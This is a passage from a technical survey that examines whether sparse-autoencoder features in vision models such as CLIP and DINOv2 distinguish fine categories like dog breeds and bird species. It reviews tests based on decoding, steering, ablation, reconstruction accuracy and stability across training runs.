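A decoded image is good evidence about a feature only if it shows the change the researchers made. To test this, Gu and colleagues put the decoded image back into the vision model and measured the feature again. If they had raised the feature, its activation should be higher than for an image decoded without the change.

For features of patch tokens, pictures meant to show more or less of a feature changed its activation in the right direction in only 64.4% of cases. The decoder that draws the pictures may have failed to show the change, or the feature's decoder direction may differ from the pattern that activates it. Absorption would cause such a difference, because an absorbing "beagle" feature detects the breed, but its decoder direction adds the whole dog.

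For class-token features, the figure was 87.0%. These features needed a different procedure because the decoder uses only patch tokens. Gu and colleagues first find the patch features that most affect the class-token feature. They score each patch feature by

$$\sigma_k = \sum_{p} \big| z_{p,k}\; g_p \cdot w_k \big| ,$$

where $g_p$ describes how a small change in patch $p$ would affect the class-token feature. A patch feature scores high only if it is both active in the image and influential. They then change the patches along a combination of the highest-scoring directions.

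The result is better for class-token features partly because this procedure selects many directions by their effect on the target, whereas the test for patch features uses just one direction. The 87.0% therefore shows that Gu and colleagues can control the feature fairly reliably, but it is weaker evidence that the feature's name is right.

Much of the change is also lost in decoding. In one test with 256 patch features, the class-token feature rose by 99.8 inside the model, but by only 33.9 after decoding and re-encoding. Moving the patches directly along $g_p$ instead raised the feature by 342.5 inside the model, but lowered it by 18.5 after decoding and re-encoding, because the decoded image was no longer meaningful.

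Gu and colleagues examine in detail the patch features behind three class-token features of birds. The same patch feature ranked highest for all three, and it is most active on the background. They interpret it as a signal for "elsewhere" that helps the model represent where the object is. A class-token feature that changes the colour of a bird's neck can therefore depend on patches that contain no bird, so its name may describe the visible effect correctly but leave out part of what activates it.

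### Describing a feature from a blank image

Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, use a language model in place of the image decoder. They give a vision-language model a white image, add a feature's decoder direction to every patch vector in the middle of the model's image encoder, and ask the model to describe the image. It answers with a full sentence, which they use as the feature's explanation. Their SAEs had 8,192 features and were trained on the image encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B. Kulkarni and colleagues compute their steerability score in a similar way, but ask for a single word.

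A white image has no lawn, branch or watermark that the language model could confuse with the feature. For one feature, the model described a "bird perched on a branch" from the top images. With the white image, it described thin, intertwined branches with small dark berries. If the second description is right, the feature responds to the branches around the bird, and the first explanation was wrong to focus on the bird itself.

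The researchers looked for more such cases among the 300 features for which steering had the largest advantage in an overlap score. With InternVL3, steering gave a background explanation for 125 of the 300, while top images with the active region highlighted gave an animal explanation. When the researchers hid the inactive patches completely, the number fell to 19. They selected these features for their disagreement, so 125 in 300 is not an estimate of how often names are wrong in general. The comparison suggests a simple precaution: covering the rest of the image instead of colouring the active part.

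Ferrando and colleagues use an image generator to make pictures that fit an explanation. The explanation's score is the probability that one of these pictures activates the feature more than a random ImageNet photograph does. The table shows the results for 1,000 features of Gemma 3's encoder. For the bottom two rows, they added a different vector of the same strength.

| Basis for the explanation | Probability |
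|---|---|
| White image with the feature added | 69% |
| Top images, inactive patches hidden | 74% |
| Top images with the feature added | 81% |
| White image with a random vector added | 44% |
| White image with shuffled feature directions | 45% |

The controls show that steering explanations depend on the feature, but they are worse than explanations from top images. The best results come from combining the two methods, by showing the language model the top images while adding the feature to them. Ferrando and colleagues also found that explanations from top images scored better when the white image produced a similar explanation, so agreement between the two is a useful sign that a name is right.

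Random photographs make this test too easy for breed features, as they do for the autointerpretability score. Pictures based on the broad explanation "a hound" could activate a beagle feature more than nearly all random photographs do.

The white image isn't completely neutral either. When Ferrando and colleagues added nothing to it, the two smaller versions of Gemma 3 correctly described a blank space, but the largest described a bird in flight. Random vectors scored low, so this error can't explain the overall results. For a single feature, however, an answer of "a bird" from the largest model is weak evidence unless it includes details that the blank image doesn't produce.

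The language model's instructions also affect how specific a feature's name is. Ferrando and colleagues told the model to "favor a more general interpretation", which suits features for textures or kinds of scene but discourages breed names. The model might label a perfect beagle feature "a dog", even if the feature's decoder direction contains everything that distinguishes a beagle from a foxhound.

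## Does the model use these features to tell similar categories apart?

A feature can respond to exactly the detail it is named for and still have no effect on the model's predictions. Researchers measure the effect by changing the model's internal vectors and comparing its predictions before and after. The simplest change is to replace a vector with the SAE's reconstruction, which tests all the features together.

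### Why 99% of the variance may not be enough

Most papers report reconstruction fidelity as the share of variance the SAE explains. The variance is the average squared distance between an image's vector and the average vector of the collection, so a breed that makes up 0.1% of the images has little influence on the variance, even if its vectors are distinctive.

Suppose the total variance of ImageNet's vectors is 100, and each breed's average vector is a distance of 2 from the average dog vector, in a direction of its own. Suppose also that an SAE reconstructs every vector perfectly, except that it leaves out the breed component of each dog vector. Its squared error is then 4 on the 11.8% of images that show dogs, or 0.47 averaged over all images. It explains 99.5% of the variance even though it has merged all 118 breeds. If it merges only beagles and English foxhounds, by moving both to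 the midpoint between them, it explains 99.996%.

These two breeds could still be easy to separate in the original vectors, where their averages are 2.8 apart. If photographs of one breed vary along the line between the averages with a standard deviation of 0.5, a boundary halfway along that line misclassifies about 0.2% of them.

Real SAEs often leave far more variance unexplained than this. The six SAEs that Chatzoudis and colleagues trained on CLIP's class tokens left between 12% and 30% unexplained.

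### Accuracy after substitution

The model's accuracy on fine-grained classes after the substitution is more informative. If the model still recognises dogs but confuses more breeds, the SAE has lost the fine distinctions. If accuracy doesn't change, whatever the SAE lost was unimportant for the task.

Few papers report this for similar categories. Qin and colleagues' test of an ImageNet SAE, described earlier, found a small loss for cat and dog breeds and larger ones for flowers and aircraft. Chatzoudis and colleagues made the same substitution in CLIP's last layer for birds and for two collections of more varied images:

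| Images | Model | Original accuracy | With reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (bird species) | ViT-B/32 | 51.8% | 48.1% |
| CUB (bird species) | ViT-B/16 | 55.1% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-B/32 | 61.1% | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-B/16 | 64.0% | 63.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ViT-B/32 | 56.6% | 36.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 61.1% | 54.8% |

The bird dataset, CUB, lost nearly four points with both models, but Tiny-ImageNet lost more, even though most of its 200 classes are easier to tell apart than bird species. So the loss isn't always largest for fine distinctions. This may be because each SAE was trained on a single dataset, and the one for CUB was trained only on birds. Its offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ can represent what all birds have in common, leaving the features to represent the differences. An SAE trained on a general dataset doesn't have this advantage.

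When Lim and colleagues substituted their SAE's output in CLIP, ImageNet accuracy fell from 68.3% to 64.8%. Yet the same SAE improved CLIP's contrastive loss on ImageNet from 1.96 to 1.89, as Fry's SAE had. The loss can improve even when the model gets more images wrong. One possible reason is that the loss compares each image only with the captions in its batch, which may include few similar breeds, while the accuracy test always includes all 118.

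### Training a classifier on the features

One can also skip the reconstruction and train a new classifier on the feature activations. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, did this for CLIP, DINOv2 and ResNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet's labels. They compared a simple linear classifier on each model's original vectors with one on the features of an SAE eight times as wide:

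| Model | ImageNet accuracy, original vectors | ImageNet accuracy, SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 79.7% | 81.9% |
| DINOv2 | 83.2% | 83.8% |
| ResNet | 80.1% | 78.3% |

When Olson and colleagues trained SAEs without the sparsity penalty, the results were similar to those for the original vectors. The features of CLIP and DINOv2 therefore probably didn't do better just because they gave the classifier a wider input. Too much sparsity lowered the accuracy for CLIP, but DINOv2 worked well across a wide range of settings.

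The features contain most of the information needed for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They could still distinguish breeds poorly, since a ten-point drop in accuracy on all 118 breeds would lower overall accuracy by only 1.2 points. The new classifier also learned from labels which features to use. CLIP compares an image with captions, and it may not use a feature that helps the classifier.

### Removing the features of a class

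Lim and colleagues tested whether CLIP's predictions depend on particular features. Their SAE, PatchSAE, has 49,152 features and processes all of CLIP's tokens (one class token and 196 patch tokens). On average, 149 features are active per token, compared with 25 when they trained the same design on class tokens alone.

For each class, they ranked the features by how many patches of the class's training photographs activated them. They then edited the SAE's output, either keeping only a class's top features or removing only those, and had CLIP classify the image from the edited output. Removing a class's top features lowered ImageNet accuracy sharply. Removing the same number of random features, or of the features most common across all classes, made little difference until the number was large. Accuracy was also higher when more of a class's features remained in tests on other image collections,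 including pets, cars, flowers and aircraft.

With every feature removed, accuracy was inevitably 0.1%. All images then have the same vector, so the model gives them all the same answer, which is right for only one of the thousand classes.

The experiment is good evidence that CLIP relies on features that are common in a class, but weaker evidence that it uses them to tell breeds apart. A beagle's most common features probably include ones for dogs, fur and lawns, so if CLIP fails when they are all removed, it may be failing to recognize a dog at all, not just the breed. The wrong answers would help to settle this. If CLIP labels the beagle a foxhound rather than something unrelated, such as a teapot, it has lost only the information that separates breeds.

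The opposite test, which keeps only the top features, gives the model part of the answer because researchers use the correct class to choose those features. For example, a beagle photograph may also activate a foxhound feature. If researchers delete that feature because they know the dog is a beagle, the photograph becomes easier to classify.

### Suppressing one marking on a bird

Stevens and colleagues changed one feature at a time and looked at which species the model predicted instead. They trained a linear classifier on CLIP's final class token, which identified 79.9% of CUB's validation photographs correctly. They then reduced a feature in the patch tokens of the layer before, added back what the SAE had failed to reconstruct, and let the last layer pass the change on to the class token. Besides the blue jay described earlier, they show three other birds:

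| Suppressed feature | Original prediction | New prediction | How the new species differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue feathers | Blue jay | Clark's nutcracker | No blue plumage |
| Yellow feathers | Tropical kingbird | Gray kingbird | Grey chest instead of yellow |
| Black necklace | Canada warbler | Wilson's warbler | No necklace |
| Red feathers | Purple finch | Field sparrow | No red on the head and neck |

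In all four cases, the new species is similar to the original but lacks the marking the feature is named after. We would expect this result if the names were correct, and it is more specific than a fall in accuracy.

However, these are selected examples without a success rate, so we can't tell how often the method works. The switch to the gray kingbird may also be weak evidence, because that species is probably one of the closest to the tropical kingbird in the classifier's vectors, and almost any damage to the image's representation could produce the same mistake. To check this, researchers could suppress other features active on the same bird, changing the vectors by the same amount, and see whether the classifier still picks the gray kingbird. CUB's attribute labels would also let them write down the expected species before each test and count the successes.

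### What an ablation proves

An ablation is an experiment that removes part of a model's activity, such as one feature, to see what changes. If removing a beagle feature changes CLIP's prediction from "beagle" to "foxhound", the vector that the feature adds matters for that prediction. If the prediction stays the same, the feature may still contribute to it.

Suppose CLIP scores the beagle caption 0.06 higher than the foxhound caption. One beagle feature contributes 0.03 of this lead, a second contributes 0.02, and the part of the vector that the SAE did not reconstruct contributes 0.01. Removing either feature leaves a positive lead, so the prediction stays the same and each feature looks unnecessary. Removing both still leaves 0.01, because the usual procedure puts the unreconstructed part back. Something similar may explain why Sharma changed no predictions by suppressing single aircraft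 features. It is therefore better to measure the change in the lead than to count changed predictions, and to test related features together as well as separately.

Features can also overlap in their decoder directions. If the directions for "beagle" and "hound" have a cosine similarity of 0.8, removing a beagle activation of 5 also removes 4 units along the hound direction. With absorption, the beagle feature's direction also contains the general dog direction. If removing the feature has a large effect, the cause may then be something other than the concept it is named for.

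A third difficulty is that the edited vector may be unlike any that the model normally produces. The later layers weren't trained on vectors that represent a dog with its breed information removed, so the unusual vector could cause a wrong prediction even if the feature doesn't normally matter. A less disruptive edit would replace the beagle feature's activation with its value on a photograph of a foxhound, and give the foxhound features their usual values for that breed. If CLIP then classifies the image as a foxhound, and edits of the same size to unrelated features don't have this effect, the features probably help it distinguish the two breeds.

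### Turning a feature up

Instead of removing a feature, one can make it much stronger, which researchers call steering. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, measured how many features of CLIP ViT-B/32 have a clear effect when strengthened. They set one feature to 150 on all patches and compared CLIP's probabilities for 5,000 words before and after. If $p_{i,v}$ is the original probability of word $v$ for image $i$, and $\tilde p_{i,v}$ is the new one, the steerability of feature $f$ is the average over a set of images $I$ of

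$$\sum_{v}\big(\tilde p_{i,v}-p_{i,v}\big)^2 .$$

If the feature moves almost all the probability to one word that had almost none before, the score is about 1. If it splits the probability equally between two words, the score is about 0.5, and with ten words it is about 0.1.

Joseph and colleagues counted a feature as steerable if its score was above 0.1. In the last of the model's 12 layers, 1,322 of the 12,000 sampled features (11%) were steerable, and about 100 moved practically all the probability to one word. Across the deeper layers, 10% to 15% of features were steerable. Ordinary neurons were steerable about as often, but there are far fewer of them. A sample of a quarter of the features could bring out about 550 of the 5,000 words, while a sample of a quarter of the neurons could bring out about 50.

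A feature can count as steerable without being specific to one breed. One that divided the probability equally among nine breeds of hound would score 0.11 and pass. The score also doesn't depend on whether the words are related, so a feature that promotes both "carrot" and "organization" can score as high as one that promotes two breeds of terrier.

The other 89% of features may still be useful. Joseph and colleagues suggest that some may only work together with others, that an activation of 150 may push the vector too far from normal, or that the vocabulary may lack the right word. The last explanation is especially likely for breeds, because many breed names have two words. Conversely, a feature that has an effect at 150 may not matter at the strengths found in real photographs.

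Joseph and colleagues also tested context features on Waterbirds, a dataset of CUB birds pasted onto pictures of land or water. CLIP had to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird, and for the worst combination of bird and background it was right only 22.4% of the time. Removing features associated with the background raised this to 24.6% without lowering overall accuracy, and to 36.6% when they allowed accuracy in the other groups to fall by up to four points. Removing random features had almost no effect. Background features therefore influence CLIP's decisions about birds, although this test had only two classes rather than 200 species.

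Steering an image encoder can also change the text that a language model writes. Pach and colleagues gave LLaVA a white image and asked for a love poem. As they raised a single SAE feature for pencils in its image encoder, the poem became more and more about pencils. Their examples are broad objects like this one. To test whether steering works for dog breeds, one would need to raise a beagle feature and check that LLaVA describes a beagle rather than another hound or just a dog.

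### Steering every image away from the average

Chatzoudis and colleagues used steering to improve CLIP's classification without labels. Their method, Visual Sparse Steering, multiplies all the active features of an image by a factor $\gamma$ and adds the resulting change to the original vector with strength $\lambda$. Because $\hat{x} - b_{\text{pre}}$ is the sum of what the features add, the new vector is

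$$x' = x + \alpha\,(\hat{x} - b_{\text{pre}}), \qquad \alpha = \lambda(\gamma - 1),$$

which they then scale back to the length of $x$. The offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ is close to the average vector of the training images, so the method exaggerates whatever makes an image different from the average. On CIFAR-100, the best setting was $\lambda = 2.1$ and $\gamma = 1.5$, which gives $\alpha = 1.05$.

On CUB, this raised accuracy from 51.8% to 52.7% for ViT-B/32, from 55.1% to 56.1% for ViT-B/16 and from 62.5% to 64.3% for ViT-L/14. On aircraft variants, ViT-B/32 improved from 24.9% to 27.7%.

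These gains don't necessarily mean that individual features distinguish the species. Suppose the SAE reconstructs every vector perfectly, so that $\hat{x} = x$, and ignore the normalisation steps in CLIP. The score of a caption with vector $y$ then changes from $y \cdot x$ to

$$(1+\alpha)\,y\cdot x - \alpha\, y\cdot b_{\text{pre}} .$$

The first term keeps the captions in the same order, so only the second term can change the prediction. It lowers the score of captions that resemble the average image. For example, suppose a beagle photograph scores 0.30 for "beagle" and 0.31 for "foxhound", and the average image scores 0.25 and 0.28. With $\alpha = 1$, the new scores are 0.35 and 0.34, so CLIP now correctly picks "beagle". The correction is the same for every photograph, and one could calculate it from the average vector without an SAE. Real SAEs aren't perfect, so their features may contribute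 more than this, but showing it would require a comparison with simply subtracting the average.

A second version of the method selects features and is therefore more relevant. For each test image, Chatzoudis and colleagues use DINOv2 to find the 50 most similar training images. They put those with the most common label in one group and the rest in another, then steer towards the features that are stronger in the first group. The labels are either CLIP's own predictions or the true labels of the training images. As a control, they repeat the procedure with CLIP's ordinary vectors in place of the features. The results for CUB were:

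| Method | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 51.8% | 55.1% |
| All active features | 52.7% | 56.1% |
| CLIP's labels, SAE features | 52.8% | 57.0% |
| CLIP's labels, ordinary vectors | 47.9% | 54.0% |
| True labels, SAE features | 58.8% | 61.9% |
| True labels, ordinary vectors | 56.4% | 61.5% |

The features did better than the ordinary vectors in all four comparisons, most clearly when the labels contained mistakes. With true labels, most of the improvement came from the labels, since the ordinary vectors also gained 4.6 and 6.4 points. Chatzoudis and colleagues conclude that the SAE has useful features, but that it is hard to know which to strengthen. The features that matter most for reconstructing an image are not necessarily the ones that identify the species.

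In an even more favourable test, they steered each image towards the average features of ten typical photographs of its true species, and accuracy on CUB reached 91%. Because this method is given the correct answer, the result shows that the features can push CLIP towards a species but doesn't show that they can identify one.

Steering can also lower accuracy when the SAE fits the images badly. Chatzoudis and colleagues trained one SAE on CUB, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet together. Steering ViT-B/32 with this SAE lowered accuracy from 51.8% to 48.8% on CUB and from 24.9% to 18.6% on aircraft. The SAE's squared error on CUB was nearly twice the variance, so always guessing the average vector would have been more accurate. CUB supplied only about 4% of the training images, which may explain the poor fit. To prevent this, the researchers skip steering for any image with a large reconstruction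 error, and nearly all the bird and aircraft images then keep their original vectors.

Some of the largest gains were for classes that CLIP often confuses. Accuracy rose from 55% to 80% for tractors, which CLIP had mistaken for lawn mowers, and from 61% to 76% for snakes, which it had mistaken for worms. But these were among the five most improved classes in CIFAR-100, and other classes got worse. The dataset also has no dog breeds or bird species. Steering vectors for similar classes can point in nearly the same direction. Those for beetles and cockroaches had a cosine similarity of 0.91, so steering an image towards "beetle" moves it almost as far towards "cockroach".

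### When CLIP learns new categories

A model that gets better at recognising flowers may have learned to detect new details, or to connect details it already detected with the right names. Lim and colleagues used PatchSAE to distinguish these possibilities for MaPLe, a method that adapts CLIP to new categories. MaPLe leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and adds a few learned tokens to the inputs of its image and text encoders. It trains these tokens on a few examples from half of a dataset's classes.

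The researchers compared the most active features for each class before and after adaptation. The first four columns of numbers give accuracy, and the last two give the average number of features per trained class that stayed highly active or became so:

| Images | Trained classes, before | After | Other classes, before | After | Features that stayed active | Newly active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
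| Cat and dog breeds | 85.4% | 92.0% | 95.3% | 95.0% | 11.1 | 0.2 |
| Cars | 53.5% | 56.2% | 66.5% | 60.6% | 11.2 | 0.1 |
| Aircraft variants | 21.7% | 31.2% | 28.1% | 30.1% | 10.1 | 0.0 |
| Flowers | 56.3% | 88.1% | 69.3% | 68.4% | 10.8 | 0.0 |
| Satellite images | 42.6% | 73.1% | 62.4% | 55.8% | 6.9 | 4.1 |

For flowers, accuracy on the trained classes rose by almost 32 points while the active features hardly changed. Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mostly connects existing concepts to the right classes. Accuracy on flowers outside the training set fell slightly, which supports this conclusion, because it should have risen too if MaPLe had improved CLIP's detection of petals. Satellite images were the one clear exception, with about four new features per class.

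This is some of the best evidence that CLIP's vectors contain fine distinctions that it doesn't use by default. An ordinary CLIP model may fail to name a flower even though the relevant features are active. But the comparison covers only concepts that PatchSAE has features for. PatchSAE was trained on the original CLIP's vectors for ImageNet, so adaptation could have added a detail PatchSAE has no feature for without changing which features are active. The comparison also counts active patches, so it may not show when a feature becomes stronger on the same patches.

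Ordinary fine-tuning, which changes CLIP's weights, affects the features much more. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on the original CLIP and applied it to fine-tuned versions. After ordinary fine-tuning, only 19% of the original features were preserved. But the SAE no longer fitted the model (its squared error was 1.28 times the variance), so the low figure may partly reflect poor fit rather than lost concepts. When they penalised changes to the vectors during fine-tuning, 67% of the features were preserved. The SAE then fitted almost as well as before, so this result is more reliable evidence that fine-tuning changes which features are active.

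Morelli and colleagues then used the SAE to limit these changes. Let $\Delta x$ be the change in an image's vector during fine-tuning and $\Delta z$ the change in its feature activations. They add two penalties to the usual classification loss:

$$\lambda_1 \lVert \Delta x - W_{\text{dec}}\,\Delta z\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \frac{\lambda_2}{m}\sum_{i\,:\,z_i = 0} |z_i'| ,$$

where $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ in the original model and $z_i'$ its activation in the fine-tuned one. The left term penalises changes that the SAE's features can't express. The right term penalises features that were inactive on the image before. Fine-tuning can then mainly strengthen or weaken features that were already active. In the researchers' illustration, a fire truck that CLIP mistook for a pickup truck becomes recognisable when "ladder" gets stronger and "red paint" weaker. They report that the method matches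 or exceeds the best earlier ones on ImageNet and on altered versions of it, such as sketches.

The method could also test whether an SAE has breed features. Fine-tuning can strengthen the distinction between a beagle and a foxhound with little penalty if the SAE has features for it, but the left term penalises this if the SAE lost the distinction. One could fine-tune CLIP on breeds with and without the penalties, and a large gap in breed accuracy would suggest that the SAE lacks the features needed to tell breeds apart.

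## Would a different autoencoder find the same features?

Most tests of a beagle feature use a single trained SAE. Training starts from random weights, so a second run on the same CLIP vectors can produce a different set of features. Suppose the first SAE has a beagle feature, while the second represents the same photographs with one feature for small hounds and another for black, brown and white coats. Both SAEs were trained on the same CLIP vectors, so the difference comes from the SAEs. The beagle feature may still detect beagles accurately, and removing it may still change CLIP's prediction. But its existence is weak evidence that CLIP itself represents "beagle" as one unit, because the second SAE divides the same information differently.

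### Comparing two dictionaries

To measure how much two dictionaries agree, one can pair each feature in the first with a different feature in the second, choosing the pairs that make the average cosine similarity as high as possible. If all decoder directions have length 1, the stability score is

$$\text{Stability} = \max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)} ,$$

where $\pi(i)$ is the partner of feature $i$. Identical dictionaries score 1.

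Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained each kind of SAE four times on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. For TopK SAEs on DINOv2, matched features from different runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.54. As a first approximation, the researchers interpret such a score as half of the features returning and half being new, but the average would be the same if every feature had a partner about 57° away. For example, the second most important feature for rabbits had no close counterpart in another run, with a best cosine similarity of 0.58. Changing 5% or 10% of the training data had a similar effect to changing the seed.

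Two runs can get a high score even if they learned different breed features. Beagle and foxhound features that have both absorbed the general dog direction can point in almost the same direction. If one run learned only the beagle feature and another only the foxhound feature, the score would count them as a nearly perfect match. Summary statistics can also miss such differences. Grandien and colleagues' hierarchy measures were stable across seeds, but two hierarchies of the same shape can contain different features. A better test for breeds would be to find the best beagle feature in each run and check whether the same photographs activate both.

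### Rare features change the most

Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs with 4,096 features each on SigLIP 2's vectors for COCO images and captions. The stability score was only 0.16. They ranked the features by energy, or average activation over the whole dataset. The top 512 had about 99% of the total energy and a stability of 0.92. If the top 512 features in one SAE pair with the top 512 in another, the remaining 3,584 hardly match, with an average cosine of only about 0.05 between partners.

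The common features, which represent things like "red" or "two women", also remained when the training data changed from five images per caption to five captions per image. Many of the unstable features are coherent but rare, such as those for yaks and Valentine's Day hearts, and Papadimitriou and colleagues recommend treating them with caution.

Like yak features, breed features probably have low energy and are less stable. A beagle feature that activates at 5 on one ImageNet photograph in a thousand has an energy of 0.005, while a fur feature that activates at 2 on one in five has an energy of 0.4, 80 times as much. Training an SAE only on dog photographs would make beagles about eight times as common and might make the beagle feature more stable.

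An experiment with artificial data suggests why rare features are difficult to find. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated 100-dimensional vectors, each combining about 20 of 3,200 known directions. Some directions were present in about 6% of the vectors and others in fewer than one in 100,000. Four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 features, all explained about 71% of the variance. But TopK recovered only 43% of the true directions, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common.

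If the SAEs had recovered directions strictly in order of frequency, TopK would have recovered those present in at least about 0.09% of the vectors, and the other three would have recovered those present in at least about 3%. Dogs appear in 12% of ImageNet photographs, well above both limits. Beagles appear in 0.1%, just above TopK's limit but below that of the others. These limits don't carry over directly to CLIP, because the artificial directions were random and independent of each other. Rarity is also only part of the problem, because when every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other designs still recovered almost none.

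### Building features from real images

Fel and colleagues make SAEs more stable by restricting where decoder directions can point. They use the K-Means algorithm to group DINOv2's vectors for ImageNet into 32,000 clusters and take the average vector $c_j$ of each. The decoder direction of feature $i$ is then

$$d_i = \sum_{j} w_{ij}\, c_j + r_i ,$$

where the weights $w_{ij}$ are positive or zero and sum to 1, and $r_i$ is a small correction. A beagle feature might be 70% of a cluster of beagle faces and 30% of a cluster of hound coats. Without the correction, this is an archetypal SAE. With it, it is a relaxed archetypal SAE, which can be combined with TopK or another activation function. The table gives the results for DINOv2, including two versions of non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), an older way to learn a dictionary:

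| Method | Stability | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.54 | 89.5% |
| JumpReLU | 0.54 | 89.9% |
| L1 | 0.71 | 83.9% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.93 | 67.4% |
| Convex NMF | 0.93 | 55.5% |
| Relaxed archetypal, with TopK | 0.93 | 89.3% |

The relaxed archetypal SAE is as stable as the older methods and explains almost as much variance as TopK. However, some of this stability may come from its initialization. In the published pseudocode, each feature starts at a particular cluster average, so two runs that share the clusters also share their initial dictionary. Starting an ordinary TopK SAE from the same averages would show how much the initialization contributes. The directions are also more crowded, which makes them easier to match. The most similar pair has a cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.73 for TopK.

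Stable features could still be wrong, so Fel and colleagues also compared them with directions that a model is known to use. An ImageNet classifier has one direction for each class in its last layer. For every class, they found the decoder direction most similar to the class direction, then averaged the similarities over the 1,000 classes. With about 32,000 features, the average rose from 0.29 with TopK to 0.50 with the relaxed archetypal SAE for a vision transformer, and from 0.31 to 0.62 for ResNet. This is good evidence that the restriction brings features closer to what the classifier uses. One could repeat the test on the 118 breeds and check that the best match for "beagle" isn't also the best match for "foxhound".

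In another test, Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects, such as different gems, and gave each SAE as many features as there were kinds of object. They measured how accurately the best single feature indicated whether an object was present. For DINOv2, accuracy was 81% with TopK and 94% with the relaxed archetypal SAE. For comparison, with 20 kinds of object, always answering "absent" would be right 80% of the time.

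The method could still miss breeds. There are 32 clusters per ImageNet class on average, but K-Means groups vectors by overall distance, which pose and lighting also affect. If every cluster that contains beagles also contains the same share of foxhounds, no combination of cluster averages can separate the two breeds. Only the small correction could separate them.

### Looking for the same features in several models

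A beagle feature would be more convincing if it also appeared in models trained differently. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one SAE on the final layers of three models at once: DINOv2, which learned from images alone; SigLIP, which learned from captions; and a vision transformer (ViT), which learned from ImageNet's labels.

Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all three share one list of features. In each training step, the method picks one model at random and encodes its vectors for a batch of images. It then uses the resulting activations $z^{(i)}$ to reconstruct the vectors of all three models, with the loss

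$$L = \sum_{j=1}^{3} \big\lVert x^{(j)} - W_{\text{dec}}^{(j)} z^{(i)} \big\rVert .$$

If DINOv2's encoder activates feature 40 on a photo of a beagle, that activation must also help rebuild SigLIP's and the ViT's vectors for the same photo.

Thasarathan and colleagues found shared features for colours, shapes, parts and whole objects. More widely shared features tended to be more important for reconstructing the models' vectors. DINOv2 also had features that the other two models lacked. To see how each model represents a shared feature, they generated one image per model that strongly activates that feature. Their examples include curves, animal haunches and the faces of crowds.

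A shared beagle feature would show that all three models contain information about beagles. It would be weaker evidence that each model has a separate beagle concept, because the loss rewards DINOv2's encoder for extracting whatever helps predict the other models' vectors. The ViT learned from breed labels, so its vectors could lead the SAE to combine several DINOv2 signals into one beagle feature. One could check this by training an ordinary SAE on DINOv2 alone and looking for the same feature. It would also be necessary to train a second universal SAE with another seed, since a feature shared across models in one training run may not appear in another.

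### How well do random directions score?

Korznikov and colleagues asked whether common tests can distinguish a trained SAE from one whose features are partly random. They trained SAEs on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, with three kinds of restriction. One fixed the decoder at random directions, one fixed the encoder at random patterns, and one let the decoder directions move only while their cosine with their random starting points stayed at 0.8 or more. The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs on one layer of Gemma:

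| SAE | Variance explained | Best single feature for a concept | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder close to random | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder random | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder random | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The second column of numbers is the accuracy of a classifier that uses one feature to detect a concept such as positive sentiment, where guessing gives 0.50. The last column is a score for changing one fact without changing others, such as changing the country Paris is in to Japan while keeping French as its language. Written explanations predicted the activations of the nearly random SAE about as well as those of the trained one (0.88 and 0.90).

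These results are a serious warning about the tests, but the nearly random SAE is less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to a random vector still has a component of length 0.6 that training can adjust. If this component points along a real concept, the feature has a cosine of 0.6 with that concept. The encoder, which determines which inputs activate a feature, was also fully trainable, so it is unsurprising that people or language models can describe those inputs. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features had an explanation score above 0.7.

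This reply doesn't fully explain why the causal editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 when Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which leaves a free component of only 0.31. But fully trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on concept detection and 20 of 30 on causal editing, so "match" is too strong a word for the overall result. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs.

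The same experiment suggests one reason for instability. When an ordinary JumpReLU SAE was trained, most of the improvement in reconstruction came while decoder directions were still close to their random starting points. Suppose two runs learn the same component of length 0.6, and the rest of each direction is left over from a different random start. The cosine between the two features is then only about $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$, so the stability score would make them look like different features even though both runs learned the same component.

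For vision models, Korznikov and colleagues made only a small visual comparison of rarely active features in SAEs for CLIP ViT-B/32 and in copies with random weights. Some trained features at layers 3 and 9 were clearer than the random ones, but many at layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. They give no scores, and most searches for breed features use later layers. Klotz and colleagues' edited bird photographs are better evidence that trained vision SAEs learn something, since untrained ones barely responded to the edits. For a breed feature, the natural control is to train a second SAE with a random encoder and compare the F1 scores of the two SAEs' best beagle features.

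### Features made from other features

The features an SAE finds depend on its dictionary size as well as its random seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAEs for the language models GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B find a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to divide further.

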